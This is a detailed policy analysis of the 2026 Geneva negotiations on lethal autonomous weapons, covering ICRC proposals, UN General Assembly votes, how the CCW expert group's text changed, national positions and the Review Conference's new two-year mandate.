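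The ICRC worries about the danger to soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. It also worries that armed groups could acquire or modify these weapons, and that criminals and terrorists could use them far from any battlefield. A ban wouldn't stop terrorists from building such weapons themselves, but it could reduce the number of factories that make them and armies that thieves could steal them from.

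Critics usually object that the rule is too broad. It would forbid an automatic gun in a fenced border zone that civilians never enter, or a weapon that only returns fire, even if these weapons made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. The ICRC accepts this drawback because it doubts that many uses in real combat would be safe, and because exceptions tend to grow. Its case is strongest for weapons that roam in search of people and weaker for a fixed gun in a closed area, although soldiers may surrender there too.

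An anti-personnel ban could be a separate treaty. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, urges governments to return to the idea of a specific prohibition. A separate ban wouldn't have to wait for governments to agree on what "human control" means, because it would be defined by what the weapon looks for. Governments that wanted it could also adopt it outside the CCW, where no single state could block it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues more generally that states that still value international law must go ahead without any that won't join in making rules.

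It isn't clear how many governments would back a ban on systems that target people or on unpredictable weapons. Reaching Critical Will records that some participants in the Geneva process asked in early 2026 for an explicit ban on systems that target people, but the negotiators left it out. The ICRC said in September that a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support during the Geneva process.

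Supporters point to earlier bans. The ICRC (2026) notes that states first restricted landmines and later banned anti-personnel mines completely. In its campaign paper, the ICRC (2026) cites the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies were using them widely.

Landmines are a better precedent for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons than blinding lasers, which few armies thought they needed. Landmines were cheap, useful and common when governments banned them. Autonomous weapons would be useful too, because Russia and Ukraine attack each other's infantry with drones every day and would gain a lot if those drones still worked when the enemy jammed the radio link. The Ottawa Convention made landmines much rarer even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the convention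 because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure, and probably sooner.

### Restating the law, or only promising to respect it

Even a protocol that only restated existing law would create new treaty obligations for some countries. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, for example, have never joined Additional Protocol I, which requires its members to review every new weapon. A restatement could also do harm if commanders assumed that it was complete and that they could do anything it left out. Panama tried to prevent this in September by saying that nobody may interpret the agreed elements in a way that conflicts with existing duties.

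Governments can also endorse political texts, which rank below treaties and don't need parliamentary approval. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Under the declaration, governments should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train users, test the systems thoroughly and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. The declaration applies to all military AI, including targeting programs such as Maven, which most of the treaty proposals leave out.

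The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in the same month. The United States and China endorsed the first summit's call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed up to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and a clear chain of command. The United States and China did not sign up.

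Supporters of non-binding texts usually argue that these can win the support of major powers that would stay out of a treaty. The A Coruña text is evidence against this, although governments can endorse such a text later. Its principles may also influence how the 35 governments that endorsed it write their own rules.

Without an international agreement, the only rules are national policies, which can be detailed. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons don't need this approval, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't ban any category of weapon, and any defense secretary can rewrite it.

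### The United States, Russia and China

At the September meeting, American diplomats said the Geneva group needed more time to spell out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when a state must review a modified one, but they didn't reject an international instrument. They proposed more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their legal duties. These steps would be useful whatever form the rules took, but they could also delay a decision on a treaty for years.

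Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. This overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon was objecting to limits set by a supplier and denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement. A 2025 UN vote is better evidence that American policy has changed. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one a year later, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This is an objection to having international rules at all, so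 better drafting would not resolve it.

Russia repeated in September that it sees no need for new restrictions. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but it still wants each state to choose the form of that control. A government could then count a general's approval of an area and a list of target types as human control, and no other state would have grounds to object. Russia also called it counterproductive to discuss the matter outside the CCW, one of the few forums where it can block a decision by itself.

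China said only that it supports continuing to develop rules within the CCW and a mandate that everybody can accept. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva group proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once launched, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, provided they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

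If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China's proposed ban would cover practically nothing, because indiscriminate weapons are already illegal and militaries would not want one that nobody can stop. A drone that has lost its radio link and is hunting for tanks fits neither of China's categories, because nobody can suspend it but its effects aren't indiscriminate. China can therefore truthfully say it favours a ban while developing most of the weapons that other governments want to restrict. The second half of its proposal is more promising for negotiators, because it would require that people can always suspend the weapon, which is stricter than anything in American policy.

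### India, Israel and Türkiye

India doesn't want rules to stigmatise a technology or hinder legitimate research. At a meeting in September, it asked for enough time to deliberate and said that states live in "different security realities". India has disputed borders with both China and Pakistan, and it would be reluctant to give up a weapon that either might keep. Pakistan faces a similar problem, but in 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban, perhaps because it expected to lose an arms race with a richer neighbour.

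Israel stressed that the Geneva report leaves open what kind of agreement will follow, and said it was ready to keep talking in the CCW. Israeli companies make and export the Harpy, which a general ban would outlaw if it defined autonomous weapons broadly.

Türkiye abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and its companies sell armed drones to many countries. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions programmed to attack without a data link, though it didn't establish that any had killed someone in that mode. Türkiye spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session in Geneva, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

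### Britain, France and Germany

Britain, Germany and France all welcomed the September report and want to continue in the CCW. Britain called for a mandate that "can command broad support" and for legal, military and technical expertise, but didn't mention a treaty. Germany wanted work on a "meaningful instrument". France went furthest, saying the new mandate could be for negotiations, but added that it would accept something else if others disagreed.

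France also listed what the experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's power to change its own mission, and methods of testing. This list overlaps with the American one, so the two countries seem to agree on much of the technical work and differ mainly over whether it should lead to negotiations.

The three have reason to compromise because they would have to fight alongside American forces in a European war, possibly against Russia, and rules that bound only them could make that harder. None of them gave this reason in September, so this is a guess about their motives.

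### Austria, Brazil and Mexico

The governments that most want a treaty argue that discussion has achieved all it can. Austria said another mandate to deliberate wouldn't solve any outstanding questions, and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Brazil wants a legally binding protocol and called a simple extension of the talks unacceptable. Mexico asked for a mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations. Panama said that if the group simply continued as before, governments should cut its meetings to five days at most.

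Singapore gave the best answer to supporters of a treaty. It shares their hope for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Supporters can reply that waiting for those states lets them block a treaty, and that a treaty may influence states that don't join through their allies, suppliers and customers. Both arguments are plausible, and which is stronger depends on the rule. A ban on exporting anti-personnel autonomous weapons could do some good with sixty members, but a limit on how weapons may operate in a war between great powers would do little unless those powers joined.

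Moving negotiations out of the CCW would also divide supporters of the proposed treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but cautioned against moving them elsewhere. South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums.

### How many states support a treaty?

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Governments vote on each one in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and again in the full Assembly. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

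| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to gather governments' views. The United Nations reported that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee, and that the abstainers included China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye. The final vote took place that December, and more than 73 countries later contributed views, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

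The next resolution set up consultations in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it in the full Assembly, according to the United Nations. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its work on the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives that year's final vote. In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

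These majorities are large and steady, but they don't measure support for a treaty. The resolutions aren't binding, and a government can vote to express concern or hold consultations without wanting any new law. Small changes from one vote to the next may reflect which delegations were present. In 2023, for example, support fell by 12 votes and opposition by one between the committee vote and the full Assembly vote.

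Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments for Stop Killer Robots, found that 130 states had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 states had specifically backed negotiations based on the Geneva drafts. Seventy of them belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), about 55 per cent of its members. Some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument, so not all of them are among the 130.

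The campaign's most quoted figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which it published halfway through the Geneva conference in November. The figure is probably the number of states that backed a binding instrument at or around the conference, which would explain why it is lower than 130. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) likewise says nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations, but describes the goal as a legally binding "ban". A binding instrument could also consist mostly of regulations, so the 98 states did not necessarily support a ban or promise to sign one.

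Even if all 98 belonged to the CCW, they would be about three-quarters of its 128 members, and the consensus rule would still let one state block them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened November agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

The opponents are also more prominent in the negotiations than you would expect from the totals. Automated Decision Research identified 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session. Half of them supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. The list includes most of the governments whose weapons a treaty would need to cover, although how often a country spoke doesn't reflect its military power. Austria, for example, spoke more than the United States.

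### Nuclear weapons

Rival powers have agreed that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

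Human control over nuclear launches was easier to agree on. No president wants to hand such a decision to a machine, or to anyone else. Launches would be rare, so human approval doesn't require extra staff, as it does in a campaign with hundreds of targets a day. Each side is also safer if the other's missiles can't start a war by accident, whereas an army may gain an advantage from drones that work without a radio link. And the leaders gave up nothing they were known to be planning.

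The promise in the Lima statement, however, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems and advisers on which a president would rely. A leader could therefore keep formal control of that decision while having only ten minutes to respond to an AI system's report of incoming missiles. The Patriot crew also had formal control when it shot down the Tornado.

Governments also found it harder to agree on turning the 2022 pledge into a UN demand. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed Britain, France, Russia and the United States among those against, although all but Russia had made the 2022 pledge.

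They had some reason to treat the two differently. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". That covers far more than the decision to launch, and it ties the demand to disarmament. Even so, the vote suggests that the nuclear powers prefer promises they word themselves.

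### Military AI that doesn't fire anything

Most of the proposals above would not restrict decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would prohibit drones that select people as targets by their shape, but it would not stop an officer from taking only twenty seconds to approve a target recommended by software.

The UN has begun separate talks on military AI in general, which could take up such systems. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the talks as a new forum on international norms. The resolution that the United States opposed in 2025 asked the UN's disarmament office to summarise the talks for the General Assembly in autumn 2026.

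The wider scope is attractive but makes agreement difficult, because military AI includes both programs that schedule aircraft repairs and programs that list people to kill, and no single rule would suit both. Governments are also unlikely to reveal how they analyse intelligence. A modest agreement might focus on targeting and require, for example, that armies record how long officers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject, though armies would probably resist publishing these figures.

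### Can anyone verify software?

Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval, because the difference may be a single software setting. A publication from the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2026) argues that traditional arms control is obsolete for autonomous weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, they develop from civilian AI.

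Letting inspectors read the software wouldn't solve the problem. A government would fear that inspectors might learn how to fool its weapons. If a drone uses a neural network, they couldn't tell from the code alone what it will attack, so they would have to test it. Even if they approved a thousand drones, the army could update them all the next day. A state could honestly keep a person in control throughout peacetime, then remove the approval step in the first week of a war, when the rule would matter most.

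Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record the evidence of human control for each attack, such as what the operator saw and when they gave the order. It would keep the recording secret but hand over a "hash", a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. If somebody later questioned the attack, investigators could examine the recording and recompute the hash to check that nobody had edited it.

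This would make it hard to falsely claim afterwards that a human made the decision. It wouldn't reveal attacks that the army never recorded, and a recording of someone pressing a button doesn't prove that the person thought about the decision.

Rules about targets may be easier to check than rules about control, because much of the evidence would be at the site of the strike, while evidence about an operator's judgment would be in the attacker's files. If a treaty confined autonomous weapons to tanks, radars and other objects that are military by nature, journalists could photograph a burnt-out bus as evidence of a possible violation. Investigators could examine the wreckage of the weapon, as they did after the Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia. They would still have to show that the weapon was operating autonomously and that it hadn't hit the bus after missing something else.

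Some arms agreements work without inspectors. Armies have generally respected the protocol on blinding lasers, which has none. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in violation of the 1972 convention, which also lacks inspectors. States seem more likely to keep an unverified promise when breaking it would gain them little. They would probably gain more by breaking limits on jam-resistant drones, so those limits would be harder to maintain without inspections.

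The lack of verification therefore gives a government good reason not to give up a decisive weapon, but much less reason to refuse a binding version of rules it says it already follows. The United States and Russia both say this when they affirm human judgment or control. An American official might reply that courts and journalists would hold the United States to such a promise but not Russia. The voluntary exchanges of national practice that the United States and India proposed in September could reduce that worry a little if governments shared records of real attacks as well as their policies.

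## What did governments agree in Geneva in 2026?

CCW members reached two agreements in 2026, either of which any member could have blocked. In September, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. In November, the full membership gave the group two more years to write the instrument. Members have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding.

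The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, after a decision made in 2013, according to Digital Watch. In 2019 the delegations agreed on eleven guiding principles, Swissinfo notes. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible because accountability can't pass to a machine, and nobody should describe the technology as if it were human. The principles don't prohibit any weapon. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, drew up the first rolling text in 2024 from governments' proposals. He later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group spent 30 days in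 formal meetings over the three years. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate from his text, Automated Decision Research reports.

### From the December draft to the final report

The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, but the chair stopped the clock that evening and the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement later on Saturday, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, along with its earlier drafts.

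Four points show how the text changed between the draft of 18 December 2025, the draft report of July 2026 and the final version.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law of war | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | Prohibited | Paragraph removed |
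| Permitted targets | "Military objects" only | No such limit | Apparently no such limit |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required | References removed |

Most of these changes came in the final week. The December draft was weaker than the July draft on predictability but stronger on targets.

### Prohibitions

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS contained four prohibitions. The first barred armies from using an autonomous weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. The second barred them from using one if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as that law requires. The third barred them from aiming one at civilians. The fourth barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they needed for training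 and developing countermeasures.

The first three seem to have survived. Human Rights Watch says the final report includes restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law. On the last evening, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that still used the word "must". In the July draft, paragraph 32 was the rule about effects, which the ICRC had called essential.

That rule is the most useful of the three, because the other two largely repeat what every army already accepts. A commander who sends a munition over a line of trees for thirty minutes can't anticipate which of the men below will have surrendered by the time it strikes. But the rule applies only "as required by" the law of war, and governments disagree about what that law requires. An American lawyer and the ICRC could both support the paragraph, though the lawyer could read it as requiring a reasonably reliable weapon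 and the ICRC would want the commander to be satisfied about every possible strike.

On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the fourth prohibition, paragraph 34 in the July draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

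The loss probably matters most for the arms trade. A state that is barred from using an indiscriminate weapon has little reason to build one for itself, but its manufacturers might still sell one to a less careful buyer. Armenia said it would have liked the revised draft to cover transfers, including the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer.

### Control and human judgement

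In July, paragraph 36 required "human judgement and control" and listed four measures to put it into practice. In the final week, the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgement", and delegations kept the new wording.

In the new phrase, "human" may describe only the second noun, whereas it described both in the old one. A machine could then provide the control, for example through software that keeps a drone inside a boundary.

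Israel supported the change for a related reason. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Britain also preferred the new wording. It argued that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls an army may need, but that humans must still make the legal judgements.

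Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original wording but said they could accept the new one. Greece said it could do so because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, whereas Britain liked the new wording partly because control would not have to be entirely human.

How much the new order matters depends on the sentences around it. Bangladesh's comments show that the draft also described people as exercising control "directly or indirectly", and the chair later said that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement. A government would therefore struggle to argue that software alone could meet the requirement, but it could more easily argue that a few settings chosen by a person a week earlier were enough.

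A more important dispute was about how long human control must last. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which it said would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody could intervene meaningfully.

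Singapore's example is convincing for air defence but much less so for a munition that circles for half an hour. A commander with a data link would have plenty of time to call off that munition if a soldier tried to surrender. Negotiators could have required a means of intervening wherever there is time to use it, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles. On the final evening, Türkiye said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase, which suggests that the group agreed to a looser requirement.

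The ICRC argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they can do by anticipating, directing and limiting those effects. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, and it did not ask for constant control.

### Are the measures optional?

Delegations also disagreed about whether all the practical measures should be mandatory. The December draft listed, among others, a responsible chain of command, limits on the area and duration of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC told the group that armies must apply all the measures to every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Canada replied, in effect, that states did not have to apply them all and should choose according to the circumstances.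 Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional.

Even if all the measures are compulsory, they are easy to meet. The ICRC pointed out that they set no maximum area or period of operation. An army could limit a weapon to one province and one week and claim to have met the requirement. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also wanted to restore the December draft's limit on the number of engagements. That would have been sensible, because a swarm that may attack fifty targets before anyone checks again is much more dangerous than a munition that can attack only one, even over the same area.

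One measure limits how far a weapon can change its own mission. Under the December version, a weapon must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly", including by learning as it operates, without human intervention. In September the chair used "material" in the equivalent paragraph because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. It's not obvious that "material" is any clearer. Türkiye understood the adopted rule to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a person has already authorised.

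The drafts are hard to compare because the paragraph numbers also changed. After the chair removed paragraph 34, the general requirement for human control became paragraph 35, and by the last evening the measures appear to have been in paragraph 36.

### Testing and responsibility

The December draft asked states to test autonomous weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who use them, and reduce bias in the data and automation bias in the operators. It also asked for a new review whenever a modification significantly changed the weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets.

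By July the chair had added four technical requirements. The weapon's operation had to be predictable and reliable, so that it consistently does what its users expect. It also had to be traceable and explainable, so that people can reconstruct what it did and explain why. AI scientists say current systems lack much the same qualities.

On Thursday 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard this terminology as agreed language in the law of war, or did not all interpret it the same way. He kept the paragraph because a large number of delegations valued it, but added clarifications. Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability the same day. According to Human Rights Watch, the references to all four qualities were gone by the time the group adopted the report about a day and a half later.

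The chair's summary retains a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This is worth having, but it requires people only to know about the weapon's faults, not to fix them. If tests show that a munition mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank, its users understand it quite well, but other rules would have to determine whether they may launch it near a farm.

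The provisions on responsibility seem to have changed less. In the December version, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. States should also provide displays that operators can understand, and train them in what the weapon can and can't do. Better training might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

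The December draft also required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations. The chair's revision of 3 September cut one paragraph, probably the one on investigations, down to its "essence" so that it would not dictate or interfere in internal matters. If so, a state that investigates its own strikes badly would have less reason to worry about the text.

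### Who asked for the changes?

A week after the adoption, Austria told other governments that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among those that had weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It says the text lost references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as the four technical qualities. The December draft had required the commander's side to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations", and states to take all the rules into account when designing a weapon as well as when using it.

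Human Rights Watch also says that the report now covers only international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered international law in general. Panama and Bangladesh had argued for the wider version because human rights law, criminal law and the rules on state responsibility can also apply to an attack. Israel replied that a text about armed conflict should not include obligations from other bodies of law. The United States proposed wording modelled on the CCW's preamble, which Britain and Canada supported.

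In his summary, the chair described the requirement of control as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", which suggests that something like the American wording prevailed. That could include more than humanitarian law, and Britain had said it would cover all relevant legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's reading may therefore be slightly too pessimistic. The difference is small on a battlefield. It would matter more if police forces began to use such weapons, which the ICRC fears, though the CCW is poorly suited to regulating the police.

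On 3 September the American delegate said the main work left was a "technical exercise" to make sure that the text stated legal principles accurately and did not present anything else as law. This is a fair demand, since no treaty on the conduct of war requires a weapon to be "explainable". But the group's task was to list elements of a possible new instrument, which could add nothing if every element had to be existing law already. The delegates could have kept the disputed terms and labelled them as proposals.

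Switzerland had warned on Thursday that further deletions would jeopardize the whole package, and Brazil had called further dilution untenable. Both then accepted a report with more deletions. The consensus rule makes such concessions hard to avoid, because a government that badly wants a text has more to lose from a failed meeting than one content with no text. Russia could call the Thursday draft "another step in the right direction" and still ask for more changes.

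### Two rules the ICRC wanted

In August the ICRC had told the group that the July draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations but mostly restated existing law. It asked the group to add the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which had not been in the December draft. It also asked the group to restore a rule it had dropped, which confined the weapons to "military objectives by nature".

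Under the law, an object can become a lawful target, or military objective, in four ways. A tank is a military objective by *nature*. A hill or bridge may be one because of its *location*, and a school because soldiers *use* it as a headquarters. A ferry may be one because its owner intends to carry troops on it, and lawyers call this intended use its *purpose*. An object's nature rarely changes, but its location, use and purpose can. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers only temporarily.

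The December draft used the term "military objects", which is less precise than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature", although the ICRC cites that draft as an earlier version of its rule. A commander could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object while they are on board, but the ICRC's wording would rule out that argument.

Together, the two rules would limit what an army may attack with autonomous weapons more than anything in the adopted report does. The first would forbid the munition over the trees. The second would have forbidden the Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, if the operators did program the drone to destroy a gas station's propane tanks, because a gas station can be a military objective only by its use or purpose. Neither rule would protect the people in these places from piloted drones.

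The second rule would put a defender at a military disadvantage. An enemy who knew about it could move ammunition in civilian lorries, and the defender would need a person to identify each lorry. Where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, the defender might have to let some lorries through. The ICRC would presumably answer that a machine is most likely to hit the wrong lorry in this situation.

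The group seems to have left both rules out of its final report. Neither the chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's list of the report's merits mentions either one.

### What Türkiye agreed to

Before the final session, Türkiye asked the chair to put a statement on the record, which appears in the United Nations transcript. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and leave open the nature of any future instrument. It said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that the report should not be interpreted as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

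Türkiye also said that it reads "must" in the text as applying to each state only to the extent that the state already has the duty. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that its acceptance did not mean that these rules were customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

The December draft said that all states "should" carry out legal reviews of new weapons. By the final evening the paragraph said "must", but Türkiye took this to mean that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. On that reading, the "must" version commits Türkiye to less than the December draft recommended.

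Türkiye was right that the report was not a treaty. France and Portugal, which are much more open to new rules, had made the same point, and the chair had rewritten several paragraphs to reflect states' different obligations. But Türkiye also said that the group's work should not even serve as a step towards a binding instrument, while Austria saw taking that step as the whole point of the work. Türkiye and Austria could both adopt the report because it didn't commit either of them to the other's view.

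The final report makes two recommendations, both of which avoid the disagreement. It recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group might continue its work. In March the chair had told the group that he did not expect to include any recommendations and would let the conference decide how to proceed, according to a transcript by the United Nations (2026).

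### The Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every few years to assess the treaty and decide what to do next. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A few days earlier, Travers (2026) had asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity.

Russia disrupted the conference's opening day by starting a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers can't vote, but they affect the text. In September 2025, for example, delegates spent part of a session on wording that the ICRC had drafted (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). In den Bosch also held an online consultation for observers in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). A five-day conference has little time to spare for procedure, so a government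 that wants a modest result gains something from such a dispute even if it loses the argument.

The main question was what the expert group should do next. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed one mandate. Britain, France and Germany jointly proposed another, and the United States a third. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol to the CCW, while the United States favoured voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law governs these weapons.

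On 18 November, midway through the week, the ICRC published *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement calling for immediate action to keep the use of force under meaningful human control. Neither the phrase in the December draft nor the one that replaced it in September includes the word "meaningful".

The delegates finished on Saturday 21 November, a day late. They gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that once the group has written the text, it is to recommend whether states should adopt it as a legally binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference did not meet the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026.

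Reuters, in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome and lists Israel among the other opponents of binding rules. JURIST blames both the United States and Russia. The two governments objected to different things, at least in public, but under the consensus rule either objection alone would have been enough to weaken the outcome.

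### How much did the mandate change?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). They said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

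The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. Andreas Ziegler, a professor of international law at the University of Lausanne, titled a post on his teaching blog *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

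The diplomat's description seems the most accurate. Russia had said in September that the group should remain a discussion forum, and the conference could have ended with another mandate to discuss, or with none. The new mandate is for the group to write an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate was only for elements of one.

But "significant" is too strong, because the governments have postponed the decision they disagree on most, which is whether the text will become a binding protocol. That will also make the text harder to draft. In September the chair had to delete the rule on making and transferring unlawful weapons because "shall" sounded too much like a treaty and "should" sounded too weak, and he didn't know whether he was writing a treaty. The group will face the same choice over almost every paragraph in 2027 and 2028. Governments that oppose a binding protocol will want each sentence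 to be harmless in case the text becomes one, while governments that want a protocol may accept weak sentences to keep the possibility open.

The drafters could reduce this problem by writing two versions of the disputed paragraphs, one for a protocol and one for a political framework. States would then see what they would gain or give up with each form. A government would also find it harder to help write the text for two years and object to its legal force only at the end, although the consensus rule would still allow this.

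## Do expert statements change what governments do?

By the time governments met in Geneva in November 2026, experts had been urging them to restrict autonomous weapons for fourteen years. Expert statements could put a subject on a government's agenda, supply wording for it to use, change its policy, or lead someone not to build a weapon. The last effect would help people in war zones the most, but it is the hardest to prove because a decision not to build a weapon leaves little evidence.

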